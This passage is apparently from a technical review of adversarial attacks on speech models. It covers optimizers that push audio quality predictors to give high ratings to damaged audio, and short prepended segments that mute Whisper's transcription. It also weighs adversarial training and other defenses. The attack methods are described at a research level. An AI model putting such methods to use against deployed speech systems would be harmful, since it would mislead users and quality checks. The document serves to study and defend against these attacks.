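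An attacker can also fool the networks directly. *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) used an optimizer to try to degrade 30 clean recordings as much as possible while keeping their original UTMOS ratings. When the optimizer modified the waveform, its first step buried the speech in white noise and the UTMOS rating collapsed. Later steps adjusted the noise until the rating recovered, but PESQ still rated the audio as poor. The attack also worked through a HiFi-GAN vocoder. Random noise, by contrast, lowered both scores, as it should.

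Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, compared four networks under the same attack, which altered the internal code of a neural audio codec. They counted the attack as successful when the predicted rating rose by more than 0.3 points while an independent measure, such as intelligibility, got worse. It succeeded on 90% of recordings for NISQA, 21% for SSL-MOS, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS. NISQA's rating rose by 0.95 points on average, enough to lift a recording rated 1.6 above the floor of 2.5. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test and describe the damage to the audio as marginal.

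None of this invalidates the comparison in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, because its attacks did not try to raise the quality scores. The problem would matter if the floor became an official budget, since attackers would include the scores in their search. Requiring several networks to agree makes this harder, but people would still have to listen to a sample of the attacks that pass.

A quality floor also suits testing better than training. In a test, the attacker has to avoid suspicion, so sound quality matters. In training, nobody listens to the audio, so the transcript only has to remain correct. Intelligible recordings are therefore useful training data even if they sound terrible, but a recording whose words have changed would teach the recognizer to write things that nobody said, however good it sounds.

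### What training on these attacks would take

The adversarial training objective works with the feature attack if the trainer changes the set of allowed inputs:

min over θ of E [ max over Δ of L(θ, V(E(x) + Δ), y) ], subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.1 × ‖E(x)‖

The first E is the average over the training data, and the E inside the loss is WavLM. The projection works as it does for an L2 bound. WavLM runs once per recording, but every step has to go through both the vocoder and the recognizer.

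With ten steps instead of the published 50, one pass through LibriSpeech would take about 6.5 days on one graphics card instead of 33. A pass through 100 hours of speech would take about 16 hours. Training recordings are longer than test recordings, so the actual times would be somewhat higher. This is a lot of computation, but a well-equipped laboratory could manage it.

The trainer would also have to choose the limit on Δ. At 0.1 the volunteers could still transcribe the speech, so the original labels hold. The team reports that larger limits cause more errors and much worse sound, and above some limit the labels would no longer be correct. The trainer should find that point before training by running a small transcription test at each limit.

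The greater risk is that the protection covers only one encoder and one vocoder. Alavi and Williamson ran into this problem when they retrained SSL-MOS, a speech quality predictor, on attacks made through one codec. After two rounds, the success rate of new attacks through that codec fell from 23% to 2%. Through a different codec it rose from 7% to 14%, and PGD on the waveform still succeeded nearly every time. Training on three kinds of attack at once helped against the second codec, but PGD still worked on 84% of recordings, and the network's agreement with human ratings on unfamiliar data fell from 0.73 to 0.55 (1 is perfect). Training on random changes to the code, which requires no attack, protected the network just as well against attacks through the original codec. These results may not carry over to recognizers, but someone training one might reasonably try random changes to WavLM's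 features before running the full attack.

Prepended segments would take much less computation. The trainer puts 0.64 seconds of silence before each recording and runs PGD only on those 10,240 samples. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so for most recordings the extra length adds no computation.

Whisper's loss is an average over all the tokens in the transcript, but muting depends only on the first. Suppose a segment lowers the probability of the correct first token from 0.99 to 0.0001 in a transcript of 35 tokens. The loss at that position rises by 9.2, but the average rises by only 0.26. PGD could raise the average more by slightly damaging the prediction at every position, and the network would then never train on the segment that mutes it. In part of the training, the attack should therefore maximize the probability of the stop token at the first position, as Raina and colleagues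 did.

A defender can also disturb the segment without training. Liu and colleagues found that short clicks or claps laid over the start of the audio noticeably weaken their attack but also reduce accuracy on clean speech.
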